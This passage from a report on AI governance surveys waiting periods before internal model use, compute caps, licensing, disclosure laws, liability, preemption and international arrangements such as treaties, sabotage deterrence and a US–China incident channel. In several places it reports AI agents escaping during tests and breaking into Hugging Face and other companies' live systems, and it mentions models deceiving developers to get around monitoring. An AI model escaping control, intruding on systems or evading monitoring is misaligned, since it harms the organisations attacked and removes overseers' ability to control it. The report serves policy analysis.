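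A 14-day wait before researchers may use a new model would not slow a company that already spends 14 days testing it first, or one whose next training run is under way and will not need the new model's help for three months. The wait would also have no effect if the new model were no better at research than the old one.

Forecasts of the total delay are modest for the same reason. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, because researchers would continue with a model that is only slightly behind. Assuming the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For Anthropic's version, Häggström multiplies a 14-day wait by six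 more generations of models to get 84 extra days.

A much longer wait would help more. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to assist AI research. In the example with a 25% improvement, that would lengthen the 180-day cycle to about 230 days.

A company could get around the rule by filing an early version of a model, letting the clock run and then using a much better version. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring the company to send an auditor a hash of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The wait for that version would start when the auditor received the hash. The law would also compare each version with the last one to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

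Under this design, a company could keep training a model while it waited. annawang considered banning that too, but thought companies would then submit fewer versions for testing. Delaying training could also let better methods accumulate unused, leading to a sudden jump in capability later. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for instance if a company needed a corrected model to stop one that was causing damage.

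Safety testing is exempt from annawang's wait, and the exemption may be the hardest part to police. Researchers who study why a new model makes mistakes may also learn how to make the next one more capable. An embedded evaluator could see what they were working on, but might have to guess what they would do with the results.

### Should a law limit computing power or capability?

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models until they are safe enough. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. But a company could describe capability research as product development, so inspectors would also have to check what the company was using the chips for.

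A cap also restricts companies less over time unless the government lowers it. If researchers learn to get twice as much from each chip every year, a company under a fixed cap can do four times as much after two years. The company would also have a stronger reason to look for such savings, because it could no longer advance by buying more chips.

A licensing law would limit capability more directly by making a company show that its safeguards were adequate before it trained or used a more capable model. Senate negotiators have discussed a weaker power. Their September draft would let the government stop unsafe models and would give AI companies a duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

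The two approaches differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests cannot show whether a new model would obey its operators. Under a licensing law, the company has to stop because it has not shown that the model is safe. If the government can block only models it has shown to be dangerous, the company can continue. Many important cases could be like this, since nobody has a reliable test for hidden misalignment.

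Amodei would let the government block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, through a defined process that avoids secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputes over these decisions are unavoidable for now. Covering internal use is important because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its research, and one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased.

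OpenAI has moved closer to licensing. In 2023 its founders opposed requirements such as licences and audits for systems below superintelligence, according to AI Business's *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

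Downes (2026) argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal is a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". The limits would be "evolving", so a company could ask to raise one whenever it became inconvenient. But a threshold can slow development even if it later rises, as long as someone other than the company decides when the safeguards are good enough.

Any such threshold needs a measure that works for every company's models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then:

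perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to 1/3, perplexity falls to 3, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Companies divide text into pieces differently, so regulators would have to convert the scores to a common unit, such as perplexity per character.

OpenAI published its own perplexity figures even though they give competitors a clearer view of its progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone. A large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which counting chips would not measure.

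A legal limit on perplexity would be easier to evade than the formula suggests, because a company could hold back a model's ability to predict text and improve it in other ways. Pachocki's measure applies to a model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning teaches it to carry out long tasks as an agent. Two models could have the same perplexity while only one could break into another company's systems, so regulators would need to test the finished model too.

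### What do companies have to disclose?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also summarise for the state the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

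Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify.

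The EU AI Act covers more incidents and allows much larger fines. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

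Lawyers disagree about whether the EU Act applies to the 2026 break-ins. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this covers the tests during which agents escaped, according to The Next Web. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents acted on other companies' live systems. The companies can reply that they never intended to test anything there. If that argument succeeds, a company could avoid the Act by keeping its most dangerous model for its own research. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, which could help settle the question.

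Amodei's risk assessments would close part of this gap because they would apply whenever a company began training a frontier model or using one internally. Audits on a fixed schedule would close less of it. If auditors came every six months and a company took three months to build a model, it could train one, use it for research and replace it between two visits.

Disclosure can slow a company only indirectly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps because a company is more willing to hold back when it can see that its rivals are doing the same. Disclosure also gives regulators evidence to act on and injured people evidence to use in court.

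### Is liability enough?

Liability could discourage racing by making acceleration less profitable for every company. Suppose two companies have the same payoffs as the two countries in the first example of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 6 if both hold back and 5 if both accelerate, and a company that accelerates alone gets 7 while its rival gets 3. If acceleration also carried an expected liability bill of 1.5, accelerating alone would be worth 5.5, less than the 6 from holding back together, so each company would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. If the bill were 2.5, each would hold back whatever the other did.

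Supporters of liability can point out that a regulator has to predict which dangers matter, and that its rules may soon be out of date. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused could use its own knowledge to find the cheapest precaution, such as better monitoring or a later release. Courts can also apply existing law without waiting for Congress.

But a company may expect to pay much less than the harm it risks. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn a company an extra $2 billion and add a one-percentage-point chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a company that had to pay in full would wait. A company with only $100 billion to lose, however, would expect to pay $1 billion and would release the model early. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers also have limited money, and no payment could compensate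 people for human extinction.

Victims may also struggle to prove carelessness. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, which courts often judge by comparing a defendant's precautions with normal practice in its industry. In a race, normal practice may be poor. Courts can still find a whole industry careless, as Judge Learned Hand did in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios. But radios were cheap and everyone knew what they were for. A court would find it much harder to decide how many more weeks of testing an AI company should have done.

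Amodei therefore thinks liability alone is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. A mandatory risk assessment would make liability more effective, because a company that had recorded a danger and ignored it would have trouble claiming it had been careful.

### Should federal law override state law?

Congress can prevent states from making their own rules on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. The main argument for it is that a company trains a model once for the whole country. Following fifty sets of requirements could be expensive without making the model safer, and a single large state could control the pace of an industry that affects everyone.

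In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that paired federal AI rules with limits on state laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. This would probably suspend much of SB 53. The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

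House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft offered more, including the power to block models, but it would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). At the end of November, Lotz still said states were leading AI regulation.

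Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws. He would allow preemption on ordinary questions such as content labels and deepfakes, but at most a very narrow version for frontier safety. The dispute is partly about time. Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that avoiding a catastrophe may require aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months, and that California might impose one. A three-year freeze would prevent California from doing so for longer than Jurkovic thinks the world may have.

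Federal preemption of state laws would be more reasonable if the federal rule were strong and already in force. Companies would then have one demanding standard to meet, and states would lose little by giving up their own laws. If Congress suspends state laws first and leaves an agency to write the federal rules later, companies may face fewer limits in the meantime than they do now.

### Who would bear the costs?

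Strict rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. A $10 million audit takes 0.02% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% at one with $100 million. SB 53 reduces this problem by placing its main duties on companies with high revenue. But a new company with plenty of funding and almost no sales could build a dangerous model under lighter rules. A threshold based on computing power or tested capability would cover that company, and would still exempt small companies that only build products on other companies' models.

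Another objection is that rules in one country will push the work to another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries. An American company could rent data centres abroad, so a US law would have to cover its training runs wherever they took place. The EU can reach foreign developers by restricting access to its market, but it has little power over a company that sells nothing there.

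A national rule could still slow Chinese companies that copy American models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that the methods those companies could steal would also be less advanced. Amodei also supports three bills on AI chips, which he hopes would help restrain China while American companies took more care. These effects would give the United States some, but limited, room to slow down.

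Some people fear that slowing AI would mean losing its benefits for good. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on enormous investment, which would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. Progress would then rely on gradual improvements in computer chips, and many people now alive might die before superintelligence could help them. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but it applies much less to a waiting period. Investors would still earn money, because a company could sell its new model to hospitals and drug researchers from the first day, as long as it did not use the model to build a better one.

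Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position, but expects governments to try pacing soon. Leicht worries mainly that nobody has defined how pacing would work, so politicians may rush into a flawed version. Jurkovic thinks Washington might act after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, which would leave little time to design a rule. Anthropic's 14-day trial may therefore be more useful as a rehearsal than as a delay. If the company published how often its researchers asked for exceptions and which uses it found hard to classify, lawmakers could fix some of the loopholes before they needed a longer wait.

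## Could rival states agree to limit AI development?

A national law can make every company in one country wait, but it doesn't bind rival countries. No court can force governments to keep an arrangement to slow down together, so it lasts only while each side has its own reasons to keep it. The table compares four designs that people have proposed or tried.

| Design | What states do | Why it might last | What could break it |
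|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Cap the training of AI models and admit inspectors | Each can expose cheating in time to respond | A secret project, or methods that need fewer chips |
| Threatened sabotage | Hold back for fear of attack | Each can see and damage the other's projects | Well-protected data centres, or a false alarm |
| Technology sharing | The leader shares some technology and the laggard stops racing | The laggard could start racing again | A gap that becomes too wide or too narrow |
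| Export controls | The leader withholds chips | The leader doesn't need its rival's consent | Smuggling, or a rival that makes its own chips |

### What would a treaty limit?

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

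*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much fuller draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until researchers can make it safe. It limits the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers could use up to 10^22 freely, would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not exceed 10^24. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be limited to 10^23 calculations.

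These limits are low. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The agreement therefore needs both countries first and nearly everyone else later. The two countries would run it through a council on which each had a veto. The council would also have to approve surprise inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own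 satellites and intelligence services, which the draft allows.

A country that broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then other members would try to disrupt its project. Sanctions might stop a project that needed several more years, but they would do little to deter a government that expected to have superintelligence within months, so members would have to discover a breach early. A country that broke the agreement openly could also move quickly, because the draft leaves existing chips intact. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them might force a defector to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but people would also lose the AI services that run on those chips.

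In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a less drastic agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan recommends a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries continue slowly towards superintelligence, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work on alignment. Change would still feel fast, since only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s.

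Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would probably reject Plan A because it offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up. But Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspectors can't settle this dispute, because it is about how powerful each country should be. Convincing evidence that governments could lose control of AI could still make a compromise easier, because the more both sides fear that outcome, the less they value a lead.

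### How could each side check?

Chips are easier to monitor than ideas because frontier developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through supply records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored data centre. Inspectors would have continuing access to these centres until engineers could build tamper-resistant devices that show what a chip is doing.

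Several imperfect checks can work well together. If electricity records, chip records and whistleblowers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, the chance of at least one exposing it would be 87.5%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a careful government could defeat several checks at once, for example by hiding the project in a military base with its own power station.

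In a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with legal ones. This is a good argument for Plan A, in which legal projects keep advancing. It is a much weaker argument for a complete ban, because even a slow covert project will eventually overtake rivals that have stopped.

The most serious weakness is that a fixed limit becomes looser as algorithms improve, a problem that a national cap on computing power shares. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. Sixteen H100s in a building that inspectors do not visit would take about four years to perform 10^24 calculations at half their maximum speed. After two years of progress at the estimated rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in a little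 over five months.

The draft would therefore also restrict some research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. This plan was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, because a company that uses AI agents for research needs fewer human researchers, which leaves fewer people who might talk to an inspector.

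Scher and colleagues also warn that capping training will not be enough once a model can automate much of AI research. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this point may be close.

Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* argues for openness about research, so that people can learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. Openness would make secret progress harder, but it would also give the dangerous methods to anyone who does not want to stop.

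### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States that can't agree on inspections might still hold back out of fear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines a version of this idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

A state has reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it is finished, whether it expects the rival to dominate other states or to lose control of the system. Each side knows the other has this reason, so neither tries to build superintelligence.

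Sabotage could start with hacking a data centre or secretly corrupting a model, and escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. The arrangement requires no treaty and little trust, but each side must be able to see the other's projects and damage them. Suppose a successful project is worth 10 to a government and costs 3. The threat of sabotage will deter that government only if it believes a rival has more than a 70% chance of stopping the project.

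There is only weak historical evidence that the threat of sabotage would persuade a country to halt a programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the programmes of Iran and North Korea. In all three cases governments carried out sabotage, so none shows that the threat alone would be enough. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and neither Germany nor Iran could respond with a nuclear strike, whereas China and the United States could.

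It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A nuclear test is obvious, but a company may train a more capable model every few months in the same buildings it uses to serve ordinary customers. A government might wait too long for certainty, or attack a harmless project because of a suspicion as mistaken as the missile gap.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but explains how it could become more dangerous. As developers get better at protecting their projects from hackers and spies, milder kinds of sabotage may stop working. A government might then have no threat left except a missile strike.

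AI agents have made it harder to tell sabotage from an accident. After Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. If escaped agents had damaged a Chinese data centre instead, officials in Beijing could have spent those four days believing that the United States had attacked them.

Under Plan A, rival governments would agree in advance on how each could stop the other's AI projects, which would make the threat more predictable. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan includes data centres in third countries and kill switches held by a rival. A switch can stop a project without killing anyone, but a government might also use it in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

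### Trading technology for restraint

A leader can also offer a laggard something in return for leaving the race. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities.

In a simplified example, being first to superintelligence is worth 10 to either state. In a race, accidents would reduce the leader's payoff by 1, and the laggard would gain 3 from everyday uses of its own research even if it lost. The leader has safer technology worth up to 6 to the laggard, but sharing it would reduce the leader's payoff by half of what the laggard gains. If they make a deal, the leader is certain to be first.

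Suppose the laggard has a 20% chance of winning a race. Racing is worth 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 to the laggard, so it will agree not to race in exchange for technology worth more than 5. Racing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to the leader, while being first unopposed is worth 10. The leader will therefore give up as much as 3 to avoid a race, which is enough to provide technology worth 6 to the laggard.

| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Least the laggard would accept | Most the leader would share | Result |
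|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 3 | The leader offers too little |
| 20% | 5 | 6 | They can agree |
| 40% | 7 | 6, which is all it has | The laggard prefers to race |

In this example, a deal is possible only if the laggard's chance of winning is between 10% and 30%. Below 10%, the leader has little to fear from a race and won't offer enough to prevent one, while above 30%, the laggard values its chance of winning more than anything the leader can share. Stafford and Trager likewise find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

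Paying the laggard might not work as well as sharing technology with it. A leader that paid cash would pull further ahead each year. Once the laggard's chance of winning had fallen to 5%, the leader could stop paying without much fear, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. This prevents the power shift that causes the commitment problem, at least until the leader reaches superintelligence. Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

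The laggard still has to accept that its rival will be first, which is hard if the winner could dominate it. If losing the race also lowered either state's payoff by 20, a deal would work only if the laggard's chance of winning were between about 3% and 10%. China would therefore have to believe it was far behind.

The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Most of its 191 members promised not to build nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but they are now extensive. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, though it probably limited the number of nuclear-armed states.

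The nuclear precedent fits AI poorly because AI's civilian and military uses are harder to separate. The fuel in most nuclear power stations is unsuitable for a bomb, so inspectors can allow that fuel and forbid weapons material. An AI model that can find security flaws for a software company can also find them for an attacker. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, points out that developers can also copy a model at almost no cost, unlike nuclear technology. This makes sharing easy, but a leader that gave away its best model would lose its lead at once, and its rival might then prefer to race.

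Enforcement would also be harder. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the IAEA can't punish violators itself. Its board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. The vetoes matter less when the suspect is a small country without a powerful ally, but an AI treaty would mainly have to restrain the United States and China themselves. It would also need a better record than the nuclear treaty, since a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be catastrophic.

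States could begin by sharing safety methods without asking for anything in return. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the sharing of technology with the Soviet Union to hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and argues that similar openness about AI would signal a wish to avoid a race. The United States would lose little if Chinese models became less likely to escape control. But it might be less willing to share training methods that also made those models more reliable as weapons.

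### Do export controls buy time?

Since 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and tried to limit its ability to make them. Supporters argue that slower Chinese progress gives American developers time to be careful. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

Critics reply that the controls give China a strong reason to develop its own chip industry. Gina Raimondo, who helped run them as US commerce secretary, called trying to hold China back a "fool's errand" as she was leaving office. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a policy aimed at both China's chipmakers and its supply of foreign chips. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as an attempt to hold the country back no matter how carefully it developed AI. The controls would do more to encourage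 restraint if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections, but relaxing them would mean giving up some of its advantage.

Supporters and critics of export controls may be right about different periods. The controls can slow China while it depends on foreign chips, then lose much of their effect as it learns to make its own. Chip tracking would also become harder then, because China could hide chip factories from inspectors.

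Controls could also make a technology-sharing deal less likely. In the earlier example, if controls cut the laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 5%, the leader would be unwilling to share enough technology to secure a deal. The laggard would keep racing and be more resentful.

### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls. During Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

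*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. The main difference is that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". But the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Neither announcement limits what either country may build. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement, and argued that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel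 for Advanced Models*, 2026). Two days later, the governments were still developing the channel and planned to exchange best practices for testing models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

The channel would be most useful after something like the Hugging Face break-in. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. A government that had ordered it would say the same, so Beijing would want evidence, such as records of what the agents did or proof that the company had shut them down. Washington could provide that evidence only if the company had noticed the break-in and reported it quickly.

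The exchange on testing could matter more in the long run. Both a treaty limiting capability and a threat of sabotage need a capability threshold that each side can recognise, and the two governments can't agree on one while they measure capability differently. Scher and colleagues would also start with transparency and confidence-building, and move to a full agreement only as political support grew.
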